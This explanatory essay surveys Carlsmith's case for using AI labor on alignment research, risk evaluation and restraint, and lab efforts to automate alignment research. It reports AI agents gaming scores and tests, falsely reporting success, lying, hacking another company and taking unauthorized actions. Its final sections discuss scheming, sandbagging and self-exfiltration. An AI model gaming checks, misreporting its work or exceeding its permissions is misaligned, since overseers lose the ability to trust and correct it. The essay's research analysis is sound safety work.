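# Should AI labor go only to alignment research, or also to risk evaluation and restraint?

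## What is Carlsmith's case for using AI labor on safety?

AI labor is cognitive work that AI systems do in place of people, and its supply is growing fast. During 2025, AI agents became able to automate software tasks that take hours, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026). Whoever runs such systems has to decide what they work on, which can include building still more capable AI and addressing its dangers, above all the danger that people permanently lose control of it.

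People who take that danger seriously disagree about which safety work AI should do. AI companies have mostly planned to automate alignment research, which is research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, including how to oversee them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that this is the most important job, but he thinks AI should do other safety work too. His argument, made in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, starts from a very simple model.

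### The toy model

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, puts all AI systems on a single scale of capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built so far, and its safety range is the span of capability it can handle safely. The goal is to keep the frontier inside the range.

Carlsmith names three "security factors" that help keep the capability frontier within the safety range. Safety progress extends the range by improving the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation tracks the frontier and the range, and forecasts where a given step in development would put them. Capability restraint means steering, slowing or stopping development when the next step would push the frontier outside the range.

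Carlsmith compares developing AI to exploring a dark cave where some areas are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a rather weak flashlight (risk evaluation) and the ability to stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint). A better lamp does little if the explorers can't see the slime or can't stop walking.

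Why not put everything into the lamp anyway? Part of the answer is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Carlsmith separates the "problem profile", the technical facts that nature has set, from civilization's competence in responding to them. One such fact is which kinds of training tend to produce scheming, where an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal against its developer's wishes. If *i* runs over the possible problem profiles, the overall chance of avoiding failure is

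$P(\text{avoid failure}) = \sum_i P(i)\,P(\text{avoid failure} \mid i)$

If alignment turns out to be easy, ordinary safety progress may be enough. Risk evaluation and restraint matter more if it is hard, because a civilization that can see the danger and stop can still avoid it even when its alignment research is falling behind. Carlsmith counts stopping as an acceptable result because people keep control, though they give up some of the benefits of superintelligent AI. He is disturbed by how many approaches amount to a plan to die if the problem is hard.

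### Jobs for AI labor

In the next essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith considers what AI could do for each factor. AI already contributes to safety progress by grading model outputs during training and checking models' written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which is scoring well by a route the developer did not want. Later it might run the whole research cycle, from proposing ideas to interpreting experiments. He also counts hardening the outside world as safety progress. If AI labor could prove, with machine-checked mathematics, that enough of the world's code meets a written specification (formal verification), a rogue AI could break into far fewer computers.

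For risk evaluation, AI could design and run tests for dangerous capabilities and make forecasts. Carlsmith singles out forecasting because it gives unusually clear feedback. Developers can compare the predicted probabilities with what happens, then use the results to train the forecaster and judge how good it is. For capability restraint, AI could look for deals that rival developers would both accept and design monitoring mechanisms for chips so that each side can check on the other. Carlsmith also includes military enforcement, which he calls one of the scariest applications on the list.

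Carlsmith puts alignment research first among the uses of AI labor on safety. He does so because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, as he explains in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. (By then he worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, though the essay gives only his own views.) But AIs doing this research need time too, so automating it does not remove the need for restraint.

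In the same essay, Carlsmith acknowledges that it is plausibly harder to use large amounts of AI labor on restraint than on a technical problem, because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He had already written in 2025 that if political will is the main thing missing for a global pause, it is unclear how much AI labor alone would help. So the case for using AI labor on restraint is weaker than the case for using it on alignment research, at least until someone shows which parts of restraint are held back by a lack of cognitive work.

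### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's argument is urgent because AI labor also speeds up capabilities research. AI helps researchers build more capable AI, which then does better research and pushes the capability frontier further. Carlsmith calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop. How far and how fast it will go is an open question, but in the bad case it pushes the frontier out of the safety range before anyone can respond.

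The AI safety feedback loop starts with AI that a developer can already use safely. The developer uses that AI to strengthen the security factors, which makes it possible to safely use somewhat more capable AI. The more capable AI then does better safety work.

The safety loop can keep the capabilities loop in check by outpacing it, so that the safety range grows faster than the frontier advances. It can also help people become good enough at spotting danger and holding back that they pause the frontier's advance. The two approaches can be combined. Restraint gives safety research more time, but Carlsmith notes in a footnote that a developer that relies heavily on it also goes without the better AIs that could do that research.

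If alignment research instead stays dependent on human labor while capabilities research does not, Carlsmith argues, AI will probably soon be too capable to control unless people manage a large and sustained slowdown. He is pessimistic about such slowdowns, so he puts a heavy burden of proof on any strategy that does without AI labor. Some people defend such a strategy because they think AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment. As Carlsmith reads them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, think that even humans would need enhanced intelligence to make that progress. Carlsmith replies that this strategy gives up the most powerful tool available, though also the most dangerous, before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

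### The sweet spot

AI labor can help only if there is a period that Carlsmith calls the sweet spot. During this period, frontier AI could radically improve the security factors, provided developers can get it to do the work, but it has no real option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot. Different tasks may also have different sweet spots, since AI might be able to help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires.

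This suggests that if the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, the sweet spot is the best time to use it. A year's pause then would allow a year of AI-driven improvement, whereas an earlier pause would leave the work to people and weaker AI. During a later pause, people would be working alongside systems that could take over if they chose to.

Carlsmith has substantial doubts about this argument. There may be no sweet spot, because AI capable enough to transform safety may already be capable enough to take over. If there is one, progress may be so fast that developers pass through it before they get much done, or they may have the time but fail to get useful safety work out of the AI. Even a long stay in the sweet spot would not be enough for a developer that still wants superintelligent agents. Carlsmith expects that countermeasures alone will not restrain such agents, so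 safety will at some point have to depend on what the AI is motivated to do.

He also questions whether restraint is a fixed budget. It may instead grow with practice, because early slowdowns build the coalitions and inspection systems that later ones need. He adds that a developer that races ahead while promising to stop at the last second "justifiably" invites skepticism about whether it will stop at all.

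People have since argued publicly over that worry. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote against "SURA" (Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness), the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should quit and publicly explain why. He wanted to keep open what he called Plan C, in which safety-minded companies build very powerful AI well before everyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answered that this is functionally the same as the openly domineering plan, since under both the good guys must accelerate. But Alexander also supports advocacy for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, an otherwise very critical reply.

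Carlsmith's proposal differs from Plan C because it asks developers to linger while AI still can't overpower them. Buterin's objection still applies if developers race to the sweet spot. Until it stops, a company that intends to stop behaves just like one that doesn't, so its rivals have to plan as if it won't.

### Three objections

Carlsmith thinks three objections go deepest:

- Evaluation failures: people may be unable to tell whether AI is doing good safety work, and so be unable to get it to do any.
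- Differential sabotage: AI systems that want power may deliberately do worse work on safety than on other things.
- Dangerous rogue options: AI that is capable and empowered enough to help much with safety may also be in a position to disempower humanity, so that developers would need a good deal of alignment before they could use it.

These worries overlap, since an AI can more easily sabotage work that nobody can judge. Carlsmith also has practical worries. The most troubling is that AI may be able to automate capabilities research well before it can do useful safety work, which would give the capabilities loop a head start that the safety loop might never make up.

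### How this differs from d/acc

Carlsmith describes his proposal as closely related to an earlier one by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive will not pick good directions by itself. He called his program d/acc. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expands the name as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means building technology that favors defense over attack without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

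Buterin says an AI would take over the world by hacking computers, releasing a plague or talking people into trusting it. Each route has a matching defense, and Carlsmith lists much the same defenses for hardening the world. Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised in September 2026 that AI for defense will be a primary focus of the company's deployment, and warned that the need for it must not excuse recklessness (quoted in Willison 2026).

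But d/acc covers every kind of technology and many threats, including pandemics and authoritarian government, while Carlsmith focuses on AI labor and the alignment problem. He thinks this narrower focus makes it clearer how a feedback loop could start. An air filter makes people safer, but it doesn't give them safe access to a better AI to design the next filter.

The two also approached restraint from opposite directions. Buterin's first essay had no specific plan for slowing anything down. He writes that the most compelling criticism came from people who expected superintelligence within several years and saw no time to build all those defenses. In response, he proposed making the people who use, deploy and develop AI legally liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, preparing a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.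 In one version, industrial AI chips would run only while they received fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt their own military. He regards these measures as a stopgap because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

Carlsmith and Buterin differ most on decentralization. Carlsmith's three security factors don't specify who should hold power, so a single dominant project could in principle score well on all of them. Buterin wants defenses that work without assuming that the good guys are in charge. By 2026 Carlsmith named concentrated power as his most salient worry about how restraint could do net harm, which brings him somewhat closer to Buterin's view. Buterin's latest alternative, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond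 One Company* (2026), combines public access to models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Public access is hard to reconcile with capability restraint, because a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

### Whose frontier?

In a comment on *AI for AI safety*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that the framework describes the debate well but the problem itself poorly. For instance, the three core objections group what people say about AI doing safety work, and he saw little reason to expect the actual failures of such work to fall into the same groups.

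He had more specific complaints about the toy model. The safety range could mean what a company could handle if it did everything right, or what it will handle given its actual staff and disorganization, and the two may be far apart. The frontier and the range also affect each other, so it isn't obvious why they should be treated as separate quantities. And every developer has its own frontier and range, while humanity's survival depends on all of them. He did accept separating risk evaluation from the other two factors, as the ordinary distinction between finding things out and acting on them.

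Carlsmith conceded that the series risked leaning too much on the existing discourse, and asked what considerations or mistakes Wentworth had in mind. He mostly defended his model. The earlier essay had said that AI safety involves many actors, and a footnote listed other complications he had left out of the model, including the gap between what a developer can do safely and what it does. He had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one.

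Carlsmith's earlier essay acknowledges that one actor's caution may not protect it from another's carelessness. But he describes the feedback loops for a single developer, and the advice changes when there are several. A company could spend all its AI labor on extending its own safety range and still face a rival whose capability frontier exceeds the rival's own safety range. Publishing the research would help if the rival reads it and has time to use it. Otherwise, the company needs some way to find out what the rival is building and to get it to stop, and it can't do either just by aligning its own model better.

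## Why do the labs put alignment research first, and what has automation achieved?

AI companies' work on automating alignment research grew out of a smaller idea, that AI could help people judge other AI. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for training AI on tasks where people can't judge the answers without help.

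Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, so the next round starts with better assistants. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains AI helpers to evaluate parts of a task, then uses their help to train a more capable AI on the whole task. Someone judging a long novel could have one helper summarize the plot and another look for contradictions.

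These are all forms of scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. People would still do the alignment research.

### The alignment MVP

By 2022 Leike was at OpenAI and wanted AI to do the research too. He called his goal an alignment MVP, meaning an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The name comes from the "minimum viable product" that a startup builds first. Under this plan, people only have to align an AI researcher about as capable as they are, and that AI then works out how to align a superintelligence.

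An aligned superintelligence would count as an MVP, because it could do alignment research better than any person. Building an MVP therefore can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it is probably much easier, because an MVP needs only human-level ability in the relevant fields. Leike also expected people to be able to check an MVP's work, since he thought evaluating research was much easier than producing it. Once a developer has one MVP, it can run thousands of copies around the clock, each working faster than a person.

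The comparison is sound, but it is only a reason to choose the MVP over trying to align a superintelligence directly. Aligning the MVP could be easier and still be far too hard, so the comparison gives people who would rather build neither system no reason to build the MVP.

### Superalignment

OpenAI turned the idea into a company plan in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, set up the Superalignment team to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

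OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after it began and within days of Sutskever and Leike leaving. Leike wrote that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI were still at OpenAI in August. Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. People familiar with the team's work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that the team never got close to the share it was promised.

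Other critics thought the plan was circular, because it needed a trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. OpenAI's first attempt never got far enough to test that objection. According to insiders, this was because the company had other uses for the chips.

### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, made the argument more urgent in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run the equivalent of many millions of researchers, who might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Human alignment researchers could not keep up with this process, which Carlsmith later called the capabilities feedback loop.

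Aschenbrenner did not expect anyone to have a complete solution before then. He thought developers could probably muddle through with improved versions of existing techniques until they had systems somewhat smarter than people. If they could trust those systems, he argued, they should use them to work on aligning the next ones.

Even his very optimistic case for automation relied on restraint. Labs would have to commit a large share of their computing power to alignment just when it was most valuable for capabilities, and the leading developer would need enough of a lead to spend months of it on safety.

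### Anthropic's version of the plan

Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, and what people there have written since resembles his old plan. In September 2024, Sam Bowman, another of its alignment leads, published a long checklist of what success would involve. He called the middle stage "making the AI systems do our homework". Anthropic's job in that stage is to get AI of roughly expert ability to do much of the remaining safety research. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, told the Guardian in December 2025 that he was optimistic about aligning AI up to the human level and more worried about what happens beyond it.

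Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, admits that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) behaved worryingly. One of Anthropic's models often hacked its test cases, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Even so, he is more optimistic than he was in 2022. He hopes that developers can come to trust an AI just short of superintelligence enough to have it do thousands of researcher-years of alignment work in a few months. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he also argues that developers don't have to get everything right on the first try, because they can improve their safeguards with each model.

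In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was still well behind them at choosing goals. The company also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These figures show that the models are improving, but they can't show that Claude has better judgment than its users, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong.

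### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic gave AI agents a whole alignment problem to work on. The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, came from the Superalignment team. It is whether a weak model can teach a stronger one without reducing the stronger model's performance to the weak model's level. The weak model represents people, and the stronger model represents AI that is smarter than people.

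The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$\text{PGR} = \dfrac{\text{result} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$

The ceiling is the student's score when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 64.6 percent after learning from the teacher has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.23. At 79.4 percent, its PGR would be 0.97.

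In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two small open models judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

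The agents designed their own methods and experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score it. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as humans did, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

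The agents may have partly fitted their methods to the test on which they reached a PGR of 0.97, because they could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. Their performance on other tasks is more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice people's score on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made performance on coding worse.

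Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, weighs each of the teacher's labels against the strong model's own prediction, and trains the student on the corrected labels. The method gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The strong model's predictions on the production data carried too weak a signal to correct the labels much, though the researchers suspect they elicited those predictions poorly.

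The agents also found shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem. The researchers disqualified the ones they caught. Anthropic concluded that the problem it had chosen was unusually well suited to automation, and that Claude was not yet a general-purpose alignment scientist.

### Ten alignment failures

An August 2026 study tested agents on something closer to the everyday work of making a model safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of bad behavior to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

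The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the safety gap between the untreated model and a perfect result. For each failure, they combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. Closing 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 40 percent on another gives 60 percent, while no progress on any one benchmark gives zero overall. They threw out methods that damaged the model's general abilities and forbade the agents to copy good behavior from a stronger model.

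The best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment produced.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But a first draft usually fails, and the people couldn't see a score and revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They see a division of labor in which agents try far more methods than people could, and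 people refine the promising ones. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

More surprisingly, runs that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents don't seem to need an expert to choose a direction for them, at least on problems with a good metric to optimize.

The study's test most relevant to the MVP plan had a weaker model align a stronger one. Anthropic says that once Claude surpasses the best human alignment researchers, it might want Claude to align its successors directly. So Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent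 for the released Opus 4.8.

That is a striking result for so little data, but the 65 percent comes from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on. The checkpoint had also already received some training on alignment-relevant data. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning, which produced Leike's worrying examples.

Monitors found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 agent transcripts, or 2.4 percent. In most, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the attempts produced a method the study reported. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

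In both experiments, the agents had a numerical score to improve. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks with no such score, and neither experiment tested whether the agents' success carries over to those tasks.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI returned to the plan on a larger scale. In the fall of 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had met this goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it says this system could also be an automated alignment researcher.

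By mid-August OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. But over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People also set priorities and decided which results to pursue. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, so they don't show how much of the agents' time went to alignment.

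In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace. That day, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence. He believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

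Pachocki gives reasons both for and against automation. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and he doubts that people will find one soon without help from more powerful AI, which is a reason to automate. But without the theory, developers have to watch what their models do, and OpenAI does this mainly by reading the models' written reasoning. He reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He proposes pointing automated research at alignment and also coordinating on slowing down.

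### Slowing down to let alignment catch up

OpenAI had by then tried a brief slowdown of its own. After its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model further, because of signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. But researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85 percent of that drop, so restricting one model did little to slow OpenAI's research overall.

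Anthropic announced a pause of its own on August 31. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a pause in training unreleased models, after incidents that included Claude taking unauthorized actions during a British government test. The pause covered only higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and most of the training had already resumed.

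In September Anthropic's chief executive called for something more lasting, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach anyone much about aligning dangerous ones, but he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Carlsmith's case for using restraint in the sweet spot. But Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. In the essay, Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and did not promise to slow its own research.

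Anthropic made a more concrete commitment on November 30. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. As Lotz describes the rule, it applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic's alignment researchers could have the new model to themselves for two weeks.

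## Can people trust alignment research done by AI?

When AI does alignment research that no score can settle, someone has to decide whether to believe the results.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes two ways to decide whether to trust the research. People can judge the output, by reading the research and checking its claims, or judge the process that produced it. For example, someone assessing a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

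Most people judge a claim both by its content and by what they know about its source. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because an ordinary person would struggle to invent it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, since a superintelligence could easily make it up.

Replacing human researchers with AI removes some of this evidence about the process. Researchers can often assume that a colleague is trying to do good work. They have less reason to assume this about an AI, so they may need to check its paper more closely than the same paper from a colleague. Even an AI with no hidden goal may appeal to its reviewers' biases or cheat on the tests they set.

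Developers can gather evidence about an AI's reliability. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some idea of how far to trust it on level 3. They can also study the model's internal workings and written reasoning for signs of what it is trying to do.

### Three kinds of research

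Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds, according to how people can check it.

Research is easiest to check when the goal is to improve a number. Chen and colleagues' agents did this kind of work when they raised scores on safety benchmarks. Capabilities research has many numbers to improve, such as a language model's error in predicting text.

Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, which he thinks people have a fairly good record of judging. In normal science, reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. One of his examples is the finding that language models trained to write insecure code become notably misaligned. Other researchers can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations of the result. He also counts mathematics as normal science, because people have reliable ways to check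 a proof.

Conceptual research is work that people can only think about and argue over. It includes the 2018 proposal to have AIs debate each other and much of the work of deciding whether a body of evidence makes a case that an AI is safe. People have a much weaker record in this kind of research. In philosophy and in predicting the distant future, capable people disagree for decades without resolving the question.

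Carlsmith categorizes research by how people can check it, not by how deep the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it wasn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

The last two kinds may be harder to separate than this suggests. One reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that normal science relies heavily on conceptual work. If so, feedback from experiments won't be enough to train a good AI scientist unless the AI happens to pick up conceptual skill along the way. The same reader also found this hopeful, because companies that want AI scientists will have a commercial reason to make AI good at conceptual work.

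### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike's plan for an alignment MVP relied on his claim that evaluating research is much easier than producing it. The claim is plausible for numerical results and proofs, just as checking a finished sudoku takes less time than solving it. If it held for all research, people could supervise AIs that are better at research than they are.

It is much less convincing for conceptual research. Carlsmith cites a remark by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that people in the effective altruism movement spent ten years trying to work out whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment, though both men were human and honest. Checking can also fail on technical work once the AI is good enough. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that human raters wouldn't be able to tell whether a superhuman model's code contained a security backdoor.

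Carlsmith points out that an MVP only requires people to recognize research as good as that of the best human experts, not to judge superhuman research. But those experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so a developer would first have to decide whose standard to use.

### Using experiments to improve judgment

Carlsmith hopes to automate the empirical work first and then use huge amounts of it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For instance, automated researchers could test debate by having one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, then seeing whether a judge who didn't know the answer ends up choosing the true one. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them.

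Some of these experiments come closer to conceptual research. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch the mistakes with an AI's help. They could also have AIs forecast events that happened after the AIs' training data ends.

Tests with planted mistakes would be useful, but people can only plant mistakes they already understand. A method that finds many of them could still miss kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of.

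Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an MVP without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without first advancing physics, but he expects superintelligence to require conceptual work. He also accepts that the case for trusting an MVP is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment of risk.

### A false assessment without scheming

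Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, expect trouble with that last judgment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that model, which then helps assess its own successor.

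Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI doing alignment research could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, even if it isn't scheming. This is because much of the work involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognize a picture of a bus even though they can't write down exactly what makes it one. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

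One such task is interpreting the results of safety tests. Developers can't test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models that they have deliberately made misaligned. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the powerful AI.

Human scientists make errors of judgment too. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and then Einstein's theory undermined it. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned AI.

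Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. One reason is that training an AI on reviewers' ratings discourages the mistakes reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest.

AI may also make mistakes that no person would. A research agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which could let the model detect that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human mistakes might not think to look for that. More capable AI could rely on arguments that people can't follow at all.

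AI already shows signs of overstating its work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. These rates don't carry over directly to alignment research, but they show why a plausible report from an AI isn't enough reason to trust its work.

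### When checks fail together

Even if each piece of research is sound, a developer can make mistakes when combining the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten can be wrong for the same reason.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. A developer runs five checks on a new model, and each check misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

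$0.2^5 = 0.00032$

or 0.032 percent. Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one shared flaw, which defeats all five checks whenever it appears. The flaw then lets a dangerous model through 10 percent of the time. In the other 90 percent of cases, each check misses with probability 1/9, so the chance that all five miss is

$0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/9)^5 \approx 0.1$

or about 10 percent. That is more than 300 times the chance with independent checks, though each check still misses exactly 20 percent of dangerous models. Running five more checks with the same flaw would leave the figure at 10 percent.

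Whether the checks are independent or share a flaw can decide whether a developer deploys the model. Suppose a safe model always passes, and the developer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this model is dangerous. After five passes, that chance falls to about 1 in 12,500 if the checks are independent, but only to about 1 in 41 if they share the flaw.

AIs that do research are especially likely to share flaws because many are copies of one model. They can also produce far more papers than people can, so there are more hidden connections to find. A developer could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

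This problem also limits scalable oversight, the family of methods that Carlsmith hopes to improve. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into smaller steps that a person can check and that together form a deductive argument. A safety assessment instead has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, say that no existing method handles this well.

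One proposal is to test whether agents can make good predictions about sets of connected events. Another is to have one team hide errors in a body of research while a second team tries to find them. Sequent, a new nonprofit, is investing in theory alongside experiments. It thinks a more principled approach would provide better ways to choose directions in automated research.

### If the AI is scheming

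If AIs are scheming, checks on their research have to meet a higher standard. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code, where a review may catch most honest mistakes and still miss a bug the employee has carefully hidden. People have a good record of judging physics and biology, but they have rarely had to do so while many of the scientists were trying to sabotage the field.

A scheming AI could also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Reviewers can reject a bad idea, but they can't easily tell when the AI is withholding a better one. Meanwhile, the AI might try to copy itself outside the company or manipulate the people it works with.

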